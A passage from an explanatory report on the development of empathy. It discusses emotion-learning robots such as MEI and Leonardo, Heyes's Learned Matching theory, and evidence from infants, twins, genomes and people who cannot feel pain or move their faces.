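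Lim also reports that when caregivers responded to the robot's distress by saying "poor robot" slowly and sorrowfully, it later expressed distress with a slow voice and slow movements. When they scolded it instead, it later expressed distress intensely and aggressively, as if angry. She gives no figures for this comparison. She suggests a similar experiment with calm and boisterous joy, since cultures differ in which they favour.

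The scolded robot had the same kind of bodily trouble as the comforted robot and came to show it differently, which is evidence that caregivers influenced what MEI learned. But learning from others how to express one's own distress is different from becoming distressed because they are.

The 90% and 84% figures count how often MEI associated a voice with the right state, so they are not clear evidence that it caught the feeling either. Hearing a sad voice doesn't drain a battery, so any distress it caused would have been in MEI's representation of its body, not in the body itself. Lim allows for this, following the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who thinks a person can be in distress because the brain registers the body as too hot when it is not. On this view, a false signal of distress could count as a caught feeling as long as the robot treated it like a real one, for instance by slowing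 down or looking for its charger. If MEI only produced the answer "distress", it was recognising the emotion, which is closer to cognitive empathy.

### Leonardo and the bad Cookie Monster

One-year-old Mia meets a large dog and looks at her father. He smiles, so she reaches out to it. If he had gasped, she might have crawled away. Psychologists call this social referencing, which means using someone else's emotional reaction to help decide how to feel about something new. *An Embodied Computational Model of Social Referencing*, by Thomaz, Berlin and Breazeal, describes a version built in 2005 for Leonardo, an expressive robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

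Leonardo had to know which object a person was reacting to. MIT Media Lab's *Leonardo* describes how the robot followed the direction of the person's head or a pointing gesture, which made the object in that direction more likely to attract its own attention. The robot kept a running total of relative looking time for each object and assumed the person meant the one with the highest total. It also looked back at the person from time to time to check where their attention was.

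Lim and Yalçin describe experiments in which the robot Leonardo learned from the tone of a person's infant-directed speech that one object, Cookie Monster, was "bad" and another, Big Bird, was "good". The experimenters used an approach based on somatic markers, Damasio's term for bodily feelings that become attached to things and influence how a person reacts to them later. Lim and Yalçin do not report how many teachers or lessons there were.

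Leonardo learned about the objects. To learn from a harsh tone that Cookie Monster is bad, a robot must already respond to a harsh tone as something bad. Learned Matching is meant to explain where this link between another's emotion and one's own comes from. Leonardo shows what a robot can learn once it has the link, while Watanabe and colleagues tried to show how the link could form.

Animals use the link in a similar way. Heyes notes that rodents come to avoid objects they have encountered alongside a frightened animal. In a 2009 experiment that Asada describes, a mouse watched another mouse receive shocks along with a tone, and eventually froze when it heard the tone, although it had never been shocked itself.

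### What the designers supplied

None of the three robots started from nothing. The table separates what each one learned from what it already had.

| | Watanabe and colleagues' robot | MEI | Leonardo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | which human expressions go with which of its own states | which voices go with flourishing or distress, and how to express them | which objects are good or bad |
| Emotion categories | supplied: the two-axis map and the information for classifying faces | supplied: two bodily states and four features for describing voices and movements | in place before the lesson: the difference between a good and a bad tone |
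| Expressions | supplied | learned in part from the caregiver's manner | not part of the lesson |
| Value of its states | supplied: one end of an axis counts as pleasant | supplied: a low battery or high temperature counts as distress | in place before the lesson: a harsh tone counts as bad |

The bottom row weakens the comparison with children the least. Nobody teaches a baby that hunger is unpleasant, so a designer who makes a low battery count as distress is giving the robot the kind of innate response that Mia got from evolution.

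The emotion categories are a bigger concession. A real face moves constantly, including to yawn, chew and twitch. Before Mia can connect frowns with distress, she needs to recognize her father's frown and her aunt's as the same kind of expression. She may inherit part of this ability and learn the rest, perhaps with help from the feelings that accompany the faces. Watanabe and colleagues' robot used stored information to sort the faces, so it only had to pair a few kinds of face with a few regions of a map, which is a much smaller problem.

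### Are the robots a proof of Learned Matching?

Heyes writes that developmental robotics has proved the principle of Learned Matching "in a dramatic way", citing Asada's programme, MEI and the robot of Watanabe and colleagues. She also thinks the robots count against theories that the matching mechanism is inborn. Those theories locate empathy in genes and parts of the brain, she says, but don't explain how it works, so engineers have little to build from.

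Watanabe and colleagues' robot had no built-in link between a human frown and its own displeasure. It acquired one because someone frowned when it did. This shows that association can connect a feeling with a facial expression the learner cannot see on itself, when another person mirrors that expression.

But it isn't evidence that babies learn this way. Watanabe and colleagues chose an associative rule and a caregiver who mirrors, and the robot's behaviour followed from those choices. Asada also describes a robot built on the opposite plan, WE-4RII, a humanoid from Waseda University in Tokyo with rich facial and gestural expressions. Its designers specified almost all of its behaviour. An engineer could also program such a robot to enter the internal state that goes with a frown whenever it sees one. That would show that inborn matching is possible too, but it wouldn't prove that human matching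 is inborn.

The robots also model the theory only in part. Heyes says that the robots' responses rest on affect mirroring, synchronous emotion and associative learning. Mirroring is clearly present in the 2007 robot, and MEI's caregivers did something close to it. Synchronous emotion is harder to find. MEI synchronised its voice and movements with a person's, but the robot and the person were not reacting to the same event.

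Another difficulty is that the simplest Hebbian rule ignores contingency, unlike the associative learning that Heyes has in mind. It strengthens a link whenever two things occur together, even if one is just as common without the other. A robot that spent 70% of its time in a pleasant state and had a caregiver who always frowned would learn to connect frowns mainly with pleasure. Researchers have devised Hebbian rules with decay or competition between links, and some of these behave more like an animal's learning. Training a robot only with a caregiver who reliably mirrors its emotions wouldn't show the difference between these rules, because they would all produce the right links.

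A harder trial would give the robot a caregiver who reacts as inconsistently as a baby's does, sometimes mirroring it, sometimes laughing at its frown and often distracted. The experimenters could vary the share of matching reactions and measure how strong the resulting contagion was. They could also train one robot on faces that match its states and another on faces that don't, as Englis and colleagues did with adults in 1982. The comparison between comforting and scolding MEI is the closest existing test, but it concerned how the robot expressed its own states. Even a complete success would show only that the theory works under realistic conditions, and showing that it is true of people would still require human evidence.

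### From contagion to sympathy

Asada wants robots to begin by matching emotions and then develop further. In his model, empathy is a kind of synchronisation that a learner gradually brings under control as its sense of itself as separate from others grows.

At first, the learner doesn't distinguish itself from others, and it automatically copies their movements and picks up their emotions. It begins to tell itself apart from others partly by taking turns with a caregiver, for example by passing a ball back and forth, which requires it to hold back while the caregiver acts. Once it can make this distinction, it can have what Asada calls emotional empathy (affective empathy in this report) and later cognitive empathy, which also requires taking another's perspective.

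The next stage is sympathy, which in Asada's sense means that the learner understands someone's distress but no longer shares it, because it has shifted to a different emotion. After that, the learner can observe itself as if from outside. Asada's example is a person who perceives the sadness in a piece of music but enjoys listening to it. Envy and schadenfreude (pleasure at someone else's misfortune) come last. Both involve feeling the opposite of what the other person feels, and both depend on a division between one's own group and its rivals.

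Asada and Heyes disagree about when schadenfreude can develop. Asada places it last and holds that taking pleasure in another's pain requires strong control over one's emotions. In Heyes's account, a simple associative learner could acquire it from a short run of the wrong pairings, without any idea of groups or even of other people. Humans may develop it in both ways. A robot like the one from 2007 could easily learn it through such pairings if its caregiver smiled whenever it frowned, so a designer could not assume that spite would develop only after sympathy.

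Asada wrote that no computational model yet explained the whole process. Several of the projects he lists deal with the period before any emotion is involved. For example, Mori and Kuniyoshi simulated a fetus and a newborn with 198 muscles and 198 neural oscillators (circuits that produce rhythmic signals) to see whether ordered movements would emerge from contact with the surroundings.

Nagai and colleagues gave a robot blurred vision that slowly sharpened. At first the robot could not distinguish its own movements from other people's, so it linked both to its own motor commands. When its sight improved, it could tell them apart, but it kept the early links and could use them to imitate. This is an ingenious way to let a robot connect itself with others while still distinguishing itself from them, though Asada acknowledges that it concerns imitation and not empathy.

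Asada's main example for the emotional stages is the robot of Watanabe and colleagues, which he regards as developing from contagion to emotional empathy. By his own criteria, it is doubtful that the robot reached emotional empathy, which requires a learner to distinguish its own state from the other's. Asada suggests that a brain might do this by reflecting the caregiver's emotion in one region and the learner's own in another. The robot, as Heyes describes it, links the caregiver's face to its one current internal state. It would then have no way to distinguish displeasure caught from a person from displeasure of its own, so its response would still be contagion.

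Some projects have given robots parts of cognitive empathy. In 2010, Takahashi and colleagues used a robot that had learned by reinforcement how valuable each situation was for reaching a goal. It could then recognise a demonstrator's action from how this value changed, without reconstructing the demonstrator's exact path. Watching also sped up the robot's own learning. But a robot can use this method to infer that someone is trying to reach a ball without recognising how they feel about missing it.

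Asada uses brain research to discuss the later stages and names no robot that had reached them. He describes Affetto, a robot that looks like a real one- or two-year-old, as a platform for studying the emotional exchange between infant and caregiver. A lifelike face could help with the early stages too, because the method depends on people responding to a machine as they would to a baby.

The two artificial agents that settled on shared emotion categories in 2026 learned from each other, with no caregiver to mirror them. Much of the interest in artificial empathy has also moved to language models. Lim and Yalçin call MEI a basic version of a feeling robot and think fuller emotional development would need extensive learning, starting with low-level bodily states and building towards more complex expressions and concepts.

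They also point out that robots still struggle to behave in real time because of processing delays and hardware limits. If a robot that learns by association takes three seconds to register that its caregiver has frowned, and its own state has changed by then, it will attach the frown to the wrong feeling.

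## What infants bring to the learning and how concern develops

Designers gave each early empathic robot its internal states, and often its expressions, before a caregiver taught it anything. Babies also have to start with something. Heyes thinks they start with feelings and a general ability to learn. Her opponents think they also inherit the tendency to match other people's feelings.

### The perception-action model

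The best-known account of inherited matching is the perception-action model, which the psychologist Stephanie Preston and the primatologist Frans de Waal proposed in 2002. According to the model, when Mia attends to Sam's pain, she automatically activates the same representation of pain that she uses when she is hurt herself. This prepares the bodily responses that go with pain, so her heart speeds up and her face tightens unless something inhibits them.

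Heyes summarises the evolutionary argument that this response helped animals survive. A mother who reacted to her baby's distress with distress rather than aggression would take better care of the baby. An animal that caught its neighbour's fear would notice danger sooner. Supporters also point out that animals of many species respond to each other's distress. In a 1964 experiment by Masserman and colleagues, rhesus monkeys could pull either of two chains for food. One chain gave twice as much food as the other but also shocked another monkey in plain view. Two-thirds of the monkeys came to prefer the chain that gave less food. One of the rest stopped pulling either chain for five days, and another for twelve.

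Heyes replies that learning would produce the same spread across species. Researchers have found associative learning in every major group of animals, including invertebrates, and most animals are sometimes frightened or excited when they are with others. The evidence from monkeys is also inconclusive, because the ones that had felt shocks themselves were more likely to go without food.

The "innate" and "learned" accounts overlap. Preston and de Waal accept that experience fine-tunes the response, and Heyes accepts that genes affect how empathic a person is. They disagree about whether a baby has any link between another's distress and her own before experience could build one.

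### Newborns who cry at crying

Newborns offer the best test because they have had so little experience. Researchers have known since the 1920s that a newborn who hears another baby cry often starts crying too. In experiments, babies in their first three days of life cried more at a recording of another newborn's cry than at equally loud white noise, a synthetic cry or the cry of an infant chimpanzee.

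Both sides can explain this. If babies inherit a response to human distress, white noise and chimpanzee sounds should not trigger it. If a baby has instead learned from her own crying to associate the sound with feeling bad, these sounds should not trigger the response either, because they are unlike her own cries.

Heyes argues that two details favour learning. Newborns cry less at the cries of older infants, which sound different from their own, and it isn't clear why an inherited mechanism for empathy would respond less to older infants. A 1971 study by Simner also offers some evidence that newborns cry more at a recording of their own cries than at another newborn's, which would be odd if the response had evolved to pick up the feelings of others.

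The finding about babies' own cries is uncertain, however, because a 1982 study by Martin and Clark found the opposite. Heyes suspects that the other babies' cries were more novel, since each baby had produced her own cries only thirty seconds before the test. But *Lifespan differences in emotional contagion while watching emotion-eliciting videos* describes the opposite result as the general one, with newborns starting to cry sooner at others' cries than at their own. How soon a baby cries and how much she cries are different measures, which may explain some of the difference. Until someone resolves the conflict, the finding is weak evidence for either side.

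Newborns have also had little time to connect the sound of crying with their own distress. A fetus can make movements that resemble crying, but, as *Rhythm perception, production, and synchronization during the perinatal period* explains, the sound begins only at birth, so a two-day-old has had at most two days to learn the connection. Two days may be enough. One cycle of crying lasts between 1.1 and 2.4 seconds, so in an hour of crying an upset baby hears the sound roughly 1,500 to 3,300 times. The cries in one bout run together, so they don't count as that many separate lessons, but they still give the baby a lot of practice.

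Researchers could compare newborns who had cried a lot since birth with newborns who had cried very little. Learned Matching predicts more contagion in the babies who had cried more. Natural irritability would produce the same pattern, so the researchers would also need to measure how the babies reacted to other unpleasant sounds.

### Is crying just an unpleasant noise?

In 2017 Ruffman, Lorimer and Scarf proposed that babies may cry when they hear crying because it is a horrible noise, much as adults wince at fingernails on a blackboard. If so, the babies are not catching another baby's distress, whether through an inherited response or a learned one. A later experiment with two-year-olds gave this idea some support. The toddlers looked slightly unhappy when they watched a crying baby, and about as unhappy when they watched a calm baby while hearing white noise that matched the acoustic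 properties of crying.

In *Contagious Crying Revisited*, Vreden, Renner and colleagues (2025) tested the proposal on 313 infants aged ten to eleven months, 256 in Uganda and 57 in the United Kingdom. Each infant sat on their mother's lap and heard a minute of crying and, in a separate trial, a minute of laughter, babbling or an artificial siren that rose and fell in loudness like a baby's cry. The mothers' ears were covered so that they could not react to the sounds and influence the infants. A thermal camera recorded the temperature of the infant's nose, which changes when emotional arousal alters blood flow under the skin.

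Crying changed the infants' nose temperature by about 0.24 degrees more than the siren did, and by about 0.12 degrees more than babbling. Their faces and voices also showed more distress at crying than at the siren, though by only 0.16 points on a scale from 0 to 3. So infants don't seem to react to crying only because it is an unpleasant noise, at least by this age. The temperature result is weaker evidence that they shared the distress they heard, because laughter changed nose temperature about as much as crying did. The camera seems to have measured how aroused the infants were, but not whether they felt good or bad.

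A ten-month-old has had plenty of time to learn, so the experiment can't be used to separate inherited responses from learned ones. But it bears on Heyes's prediction that contagion will vary between cultures. Vreden and colleagues expected Ugandan infants to show less emotion in their behaviour than British infants, since mothers in rural African communities often prefer calm, inexpressive babies, but they found no such difference. The British infants' noses changed temperature more, but this was true across the sounds in general, so it isn't evidence of stronger contagion in particular. Measuring how often each infant's caregivers mirrored their emotions would be a fairer test of Heyes's prediction.

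### Newborns who copy faces

Newborn imitation would be stronger evidence for inherited matching than contagious crying, because a baby can hear herself cry but can't see herself stick out her tongue. If a baby only days old copies an adult who sticks out his tongue, something must already connect the sight of his face with the feel of hers. Meltzoff and Moore reported in 1977 that newborns do this, and many textbooks have repeated the claim.

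Babies stick out their tongues even when they haven't seen anyone else do it, particularly when something interests them. A test of imitation therefore has to check whether they do it more after seeing someone stick out their tongue than after seeing, say, an open mouth. In 2016 Oostenbroek and colleagues made this comparison for eleven gestures with more than a hundred infants, tested at one, three, six and nine weeks. Heyes reports that they found no evidence of imitation. Meltzoff and others have since reanalysed the data and argue that the infants did imitate tongue protrusion.

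Even clear evidence that babies copy adults' facial movements would not be enough to show that empathy is inherited. A baby can copy an adult who sticks out their tongue without feeling anything the adult feels.

### What twins and genomes show

A different way to look for an inherited mechanism is to ask whether empathy runs in families for genetic reasons. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that comes from differences in their genes. Researchers often estimate it by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share half on average. If r is the correlation between twins' scores, a rough estimate is

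h² = 2(r_identical − r_fraternal)

The difference is doubled because it reflects only half the genetic effect. The method assumes that both kinds of twins share their surroundings to the same extent.

*The Developmental Origins of a Disposition Toward Empathy* (Knafo, Zahn-Waxler and colleagues, 2008) studied 409 pairs of twins in Colorado. An examiner pretended to shut her finger in a suitcase, and the mother pretended to hurt her knee as she got up from the floor. There were two similar pretend accidents in the laboratory. Observers watched the recordings and rated how concerned each child looked and how hard the child tried to find out what had happened. The table applies the rough formula to the average correlations.

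| Age in months | Identical twins | Fraternal twins | Rough heritability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.33 | none |
| 24 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 26% |
| 36 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 28% |

Knafo and colleagues also used a fuller model to estimate why children differed in the part of empathy common to all the ratings. Genes accounted for none of the differences at 14 and 20 months, 34% at 24 months and 47% at 36 months. The surroundings that twins share, such as their home, accounted for 69% at 14 months and none at 36 months. These estimates are imprecise. At 24 months, for example, the genetic share could plausibly have been anywhere from zero to 74%.

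In older children and adults too, estimates of heritability depend on what researchers measure. Abramson, Uzefovsky and colleagues (2020), in *The genetic and environmental origins of emotional and cognitive empathy*, pooled the twin research and found that sharing others' emotions was about 48% heritable and understanding them about 27%. When parents rated their children in *Genetic and environmental influences on structure of the social brain in childhood*, the estimate for empathy was 59%. Parents may exaggerate how alike identical twins are, which would raise the estimate.

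Genome-wide studies test millions of common genetic variants for links to a trait. *Genome-wide analyses of self-reported empathy* (Warrier, Toro and colleagues, 2018) covered 46,861 customers of the genetics company 23andMe who had filled in a questionnaire about their own empathy. Common variants together accounted for 11% of the differences in their scores, but no single variant passed the threshold for a reliable finding. *Genome-wide association study of emotional empathy in children* (Woodbury-Smith, Paterson and colleagues, 2020) also found no such variant among 4,780 eight-year-olds, although it measured skill at recognising emotions.

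The failure to find individual variants for empathy may mostly reflect small samples, since larger studies have found variants associated with other social and personality traits. Ridker, Plomin and colleagues (2025), in *Genome-wide analysis of social behaviour in context*, studied 73,321 people aged 2 to 29 and found six places in the genome associated with unhelpful behaviour and trouble with peers. Common variants accounted for only 2–7% of the differences. *Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality* (2026) identified 1,260 variants for broad personality traits, such as agreeableness and extraversion, in up to 1.14 million participants. Common variants explained less than a tenth of the variation in each trait. Studies like these usually give lower figures than twin studies, partly because they miss rare variants.

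### Why heritable empathy need not mean inherited matching

Suppose Mia inherits a strong interest in faces and Sam does not. Mia will spend more time looking at people while she is happy or upset, so she will get more of the paired experiences that Learned Matching requires. She will probably become more empathic than Sam. The difference will be partly genetic, but she will have learned every link between other people's feelings and her own.

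Heyes suggests that what people inherit may be social motivation like this, skill at identifying emotions, or the ability to control their own. Twin studies can't separate these from inherited matching because their measures mix several things. A child in the Colorado study could earn a high score without feeling any pain, by looking from the examiner's finger to her face and asking "Owie?" To show that matching is inherited, researchers would need evidence that genes make people respond to distress with distress in particular, and not just respond more strongly or pay more attention.

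Low heritability would not rule out an inherited mechanism either. Almost everyone is born with two legs, and most differences in the number of legs come from accidents, so the heritability of leg number is close to zero even though having two legs is inherited. If all babies inherited the same matching mechanism, it would contribute nothing to the differences between them, and the twin method could not detect it.

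A compromise between the two views is that babies might inherit no links but learn matching ones more easily. Biases of this kind exist elsewhere. For example, rats readily learn that a taste predicts nausea but are slow to learn that it predicts a shock. Heyes found no such bias for emotions, and the 1982 experiment with adults counts against a large one.

That experiment doesn't rule out a modest bias, because adults already have strong matching links. Under the learning rule described earlier, with a learning speed of 0.2, a matching trial adds 0.2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.04 to a link with a strength of 0.8, while a mismatched trial subtracts 0.2 × (1 + 0.8) = 0.36. Even if a bias halved the speed of learning from mismatches, a mismatched trial would still subtract 0.18, so adults would unlearn quickly with or without the bias. A better experiment would use expressions that the participants had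 never seen, so that both kinds of link started from zero.

### From catching distress to caring about it

Whatever its origin, contagion gives Mia a reason to cry when Sam cries, but not a reason to help him, since she could escape the feeling by leaving. The American psychologist Martin Hoffman proposed an influential account of how children progress from crying to helping, mainly by coming to understand whose distress it is.

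In her first year, Mia cries when another baby cries and doesn't distinguish his distress from hers. Around her first birthday, when she sees another child fall, she may look ready to cry and bury her face in her father's lap, as if she had fallen herself. By the middle of her second year, she knows the other child is in trouble but assumes he needs what she would need, so she may fetch her own father even when the child's father is right there. From the age of two or three, she gets better at working out what he needs. Mia has reached this stage when, at four, she runs for Sam's father instead of her own. Later in childhood, she can also feel for whole groups of people, and for people whose lives are hard even if they look cheerful at the moment.

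Observations of toddlers fit the middle of this sequence well. Spaulding and colleagues describe a 1992 study in which Zahn-Waxler and colleagues followed children's reactions to distressed adults. Between 13 and 24 months, the children showed more concern and gradually began trying to do something instead of becoming distressed themselves. In the Colorado twins, concern rose mainly between 14 and 20 months, while attempts to find out what was wrong kept increasing up to 36 months.

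Children's understanding of themselves also changes during this period. In the mirror test, an experimenter secretly puts a spot of rouge on a child's nose and shows her a mirror. Children usually start to touch their own nose, rather than the reflection, between 18 and 24 months. Toddlers who passed this test were more empathic towards an adult whose toy had broken. In 2009 Nichols, Svetlova and Brownell found a similar connection between self-awareness and empathy towards another child, after taking age into account. These findings support Hoffman's emphasis on the self-other distinction, though a toddler who is generally ahead of her age might do well at both.

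The beginning of Hoffman's sequence is less well supported. According to Vreden and colleagues, other research has found that infants under one react to others' distress with concern as well as distress of their own, although they rarely try to help. Vreden and colleagues also note that some classic experiments on contagious crying played four to six minutes of crying, and that babies often became upset only after two or three. Babies who hear just one minute rarely become upset. Hoffman's view that contagion dominates the first year may therefore partly reflect the length of the recordings.

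If concern appears before a child can recognise herself in a mirror, it can't depend on that kind of self-awareness. Young infants may have a simpler sense of themselves as something that acts on the world, and this could be enough for them to attend to someone else's distress without confusing it with their own. Knowing how to help would take longer to develop. In a study by Svetlova and colleagues, one-year-olds readily helped an adult who was trying to do something, but had great difficulty when the adult needed help because of a negative emotion. Two-year-olds were better at both kinds of helping and needed fewer hints.

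Concern at these ages is easy to overestimate. The Colorado study counted a briefly furrowed brow as slight concern, but a puzzled child might furrow her brow too. In a separate comparison, 12-month-olds were neither interested in a crying peer nor concerned about one. *The typical and atypical development of empathy* reports that children under three, observed in their everyday surroundings, were mostly indifferent when a classmate cried.

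Concern also requires a child to control her own distress, and the parts of the brain that support this keep developing into early adulthood. Eisenberg and colleagues showed children from second to fifth grade a video about a mother and her two injured children after a car accident, then gave them a chance to help the family. The more personal distress the children's faces showed, the less they helped. Spaulding and colleagues conclude that sympathy develops later than empathy because it depends on this control. Control explains how a child can stay with someone who is suffering, but not why she wants that person to feel better. Researchers disagree about whether she could learn to want this through reward alone.

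### What upbringing changes

Since shared surroundings accounted for so much of the variation at 14 months, something about a toddler's home probably matters. Hoffman thought explanations were especially important. A father who says "Look, you pushed him and now he's crying" connects what Mia did with how Sam feels, which a smack or a shouted "No!" does not. In a 1979 study by Zahn-Waxler, Radke-Yarrow and King, toddlers whose mothers gave such explanations with obvious feeling were more likely to make amends for distress they had caused and to help when they had not caused it. But the study was small and observational, and it may be easier to explain things to a child who already cares.

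The lower empathy of depressed mothers' children, which Heyes attributes to missed mirroring, may begin too early for that explanation. These mothers' newborns already show weaker contagious reactions to crying, according to *The typical and atypical development of empathy*. Newborns have had little time to miss mirroring, so at least part of the difference must have another cause, such as genes or conditions in the womb.

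Abuse can change how toddlers respond to another child's distress. In 1985 Main and George compared ten abused toddlers at day care with ten non-abused toddlers from similarly disadvantaged families. None of the abused toddlers showed concern when another child was upset. They often reacted with fear or anger, and some attacked the crying child. An associative learner might react this way if crying at home usually came just before someone hurt her. But ten children is a very small sample, and genes inherited from the parents could also have contributed.

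Severe deprivation also has lasting effects, but they are weaker evidence about empathy. Michael Rutter and colleagues followed children whom British families had adopted from Romanian institutions in the early 1990s. Those who had spent more than six months there were more likely to have long-term problems, including autism-like traits and indiscriminate friendliness towards strangers, although some did well. The institutions had deprived them of food, conversation and play as well as affectionate caregivers, so nobody can attribute the problems to a lack of shared emotion in particular.

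### When ordinary upbringing is not enough

Some children show little guilt or concern for others even though their parents treat them much as other parents treat their children. Psychologists describe them as having callous-unemotional traits, which also include shallow emotions and indifference to how well they do at school or elsewhere. These children have an increased risk of serious antisocial behaviour, but many never develop it.

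Genes seem to play a large part in callous-unemotional traits. In a 2005 study of British seven-year-old twins, Viding and colleagues estimated that genes accounted for about two-thirds of the difference between children with extremely high scores for these traits and the rest. In 1997, Frick and colleagues found that poor parenting was linked to more behaviour problems in other children but not in those with high callous-unemotional traits. This suggests that the usual methods of discipline have less effect on children with these traits.

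Upbringing still matters. Hyde and colleagues (2016) studied adopted toddlers and found more callous-unemotional behaviour in those whose birth mothers had been antisocial, even though the toddlers had had little contact with them. The connection was much weaker when the adoptive mother often praised and encouraged the child. Children with a strong predisposition to this behaviour may need more warmth than most children do.

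A child could have a normal capacity for association and still not become very empathic, so these traits don't necessarily show that some children lack an inherited matching mechanism. In 2006 Dadds and colleagues found that boys with high callous-unemotional traits were bad at recognising fearful faces, and that the problem temporarily disappeared when the experimenters told them to look at the eyes. A child who seldom looks at people's eyes would have fewer chances to connect their fear with his own. He might also feel less fear himself, which would leave him with less to connect.

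### What the learning account takes as given

Heyes predicts emotional contagion in any species that meets four conditions. Other individuals can supply one of them, which is that the learner's own emotions regularly coincide with signs of the same emotions in others. The learner has to bring the other three:

1. Emotions and ways of expressing them. Association can connect Mia's distress with the sight of a frown, but it can't create distress in a baby who never feels any. Mia must also cry and frown when she is upset before anyone teaches her to. Otherwise she would have no cries of her own to learn from, and her father would have nothing to mirror.
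2. The ability to detect other people's expressions. She has to pay attention to faces and voices, and to recognise different people's frowns as the same kind of expression.
3. The capacity to associate, including the ability to notice whether one event reliably predicts another.

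## Whether one must have felt the same thing oneself

Heyes's account requires a learner with feelings of her own, but it leaves open which ones she needs. Mia has scraped her own knees, and many people would say that this is how she knows what Sam is going through. The common claim that nobody can understand a feeling they have never had could mean any of these:

- Mia must have had the same experience, so she needs to have hurt her own knee.
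- She must have had a comparable experience, such as a toothache or perhaps a bad fright.
- She must have feelings of some kind.

Some psychologists hold a view close to the strictest version. *Different faces of empathy* (Israelashvili, Sauter and Fischer, 2020) describes the perception-action model as holding that observers without a similar experience lack the representations they need to make sense of another person's emotional state. The rats that froze at a cage-mate's shocks only after being shocked themselves seem to fit this model, but freezing is a sign of fear caught from another rat, not of understanding. People who have lacked a particular experience or bodily response since birth offer a better test.

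### People who cannot feel pain

Rare genetic defects leave some people unable to feel physical pain from birth, a condition called congenital insensitivity to pain. In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), the neurologist Nicolas Danziger and his colleagues compared people who have this condition with people who feel pain normally. Both groups rated imaginary painful situations described in words, judged how much pain people's facial expressions showed, and rated video clips of painful events in which nobody visibly or audibly reacted.

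The pain-insensitive participants rated the described situations much as the others did, perhaps because a person can learn from other people that a burn is worse than a pinch. They were also about as ready as the others to see pain in a face. But they rated the pain in the silent clips lower, their ratings varied more from person to person, and the clips upset them less. If Mia had this condition, she would probably know Sam was in pain if he cried, but she might not think much of it if he hit his knee hard and made no sound.

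Oddly, the two groups agreed about injuries described in words but disagreed about injuries shown on film. One explanation is that people who feel pain rate a clip partly by how much it makes them wince, whereas anyone can use general knowledge to rate a verbal description.

Among the pain-insensitive people, those who scored higher on emotional empathy judged other people's pain to be greater, both from faces and from the clips. The comparison group showed no such connection. Danziger and his colleagues concluded that people can perceive and empathize with others' pain without normal experience of pain themselves, but may badly underestimate it when emotional cues are missing, unless they are empathic enough to compensate.

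Danziger's group then looked for what made up for it. In a 2009 brain-imaging study, participants saw pictures such as a finger caught in shears and a man's face screwed up in pain. Two regions that respond to one's own pain, the anterior insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, were active to a similar degree in both groups, though Danziger had expected a huge difference. Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can’t feel mine* describes the study but doesn't give the group sizes.

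The groups differed along the midline of the brain, in regions that help people take an emotional perspective. According to *Walking a fine line*, a review of empathy in physicians, pain-insensitive people with higher empathy scores had more activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and, when they looked at pained faces, in part of the posterior cingulate cortex. In the comparison group, activity in these regions was largely unrelated to how empathic a person was. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, the researchers interpreted this as a sign that pain-insensitive people used perspective-taking to compensate for being unable to simulate the sensory side of pain. Danziger told Science News that the process is "far from automatic" and that these people may be relating the injuries they see to emotional pain they have felt.

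The similar activity in the insula and cingulate can't show that Danziger's participants were sharing pain. Cocks, in *hard to ignore*, quotes a different study in which experimenters applied normally painful pressure to pain-insensitive people in a scanner. The brain regions usually associated with pain responded normally, although these people feel no pain, so activity there can't show that someone is feeling pain.

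People born without a particular body part offer a similar test. *Pain suffering and the self* reports that when they see someone injured in that part, only brain regions involved in emotional empathy respond, including the anterior insula. It adds that both they and pain-insensitive people feel distress when they see bodily damage. The 2006 experiment suggests that this distress is weaker than usual in pain-insensitive people.

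### People who cannot mimic a face

Mia's face tightens slightly when she sees Sam wince. According to motor simulation theory, she needs this imitation, or at least the brain activity behind it, to read his expression quickly and accurately. If so, people born with a paralysed face should find expressions harder to read than other people do.

Vannuscorps, Andres and Caramazza (2020), in *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation*, tested eleven people with Moebius syndrome, a rare condition that causes severe or complete facial paralysis from birth. They compared each of them with 25 highly educated young adults on five difficult tasks. The tasks included naming an expression shown for 150 milliseconds, reading a state of mind such as scepticism from the eyes alone, and telling a real smile from a forced one.

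To count as typical, a participant had to score no lower than 0.85 standard deviations below the comparison group's average on every task. About a fifth of people score below that cutoff on any one task. If scores on the five tasks were unrelated, only about a third of people with ordinary faces would pass them all (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The scores are probably correlated, so more would pass.

Two of the eleven participants with Moebius syndrome passed all five expression-recognition tasks. Both had severe facial paralysis, and when they tried to imitate six basic expressions, people in the comparison group couldn't tell which expression was which. The other nine fell short on at least one task. But Moebius syndrome often affects vision too, and seven of these nine did as badly or worse at recognising individual faces or emotion in speech, neither of which should depend on copying an expression.

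Two people who can read faces without mimicking them are enough to refute the claim that everyone needs mimicry to do so, but they don't show that mimicry is useless to people who are able to do it. The two might also have learned to read faces in an unusual way. Vannuscorps and colleagues think this unlikely, because the two made the same kinds of mistakes as everyone else. *Degenerate pathway for processing smile and other emotional expressions* examines the possibility using recordings of brain activity in people with facial paralysis.

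Other evidence is mixed. In an earlier study that Vannuscorps and colleagues cite, 37 people with the syndrome named the emotions in photographs about as well as 37 people without it. *Autonomic Responses to Emotional Stimuli in Children Affected by Facial Palsy* criticises that study for assessing participants' performance and disabilities only indirectly. It also argues for testing children, who have had less time to develop ways to compensate.

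*Children with facial paralysis due to Moebius syndrome exhibit reduced autonomic modulation* reports such a test, with 13 affected nine-year-olds and 16 others. The affected children were slightly worse at recognising emotions, and their bodies responded less to other people's expressions, as measured by facial temperature and by how their heart rate varied with their breathing. The study attributes this to their inability to make facial expressions.

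Learned Matching suggests another possibility. A baby whose face doesn't move gives her father no frown to copy, so she may see fewer frowns while she is upset and form weaker links between frowns and distress. He can still respond to her crying, so she would still have some chance to learn those links. Either way, mimicry may matter more for sharing a feeling than for naming it.

### People who cannot identify their own feelings

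People with alexithymia have difficulty identifying their own emotions. Someone with alexithymia might notice that her heart is racing and not know whether she is frightened or angry. If people understand others by consulting their own feelings, she should have trouble understanding other people's feelings too.

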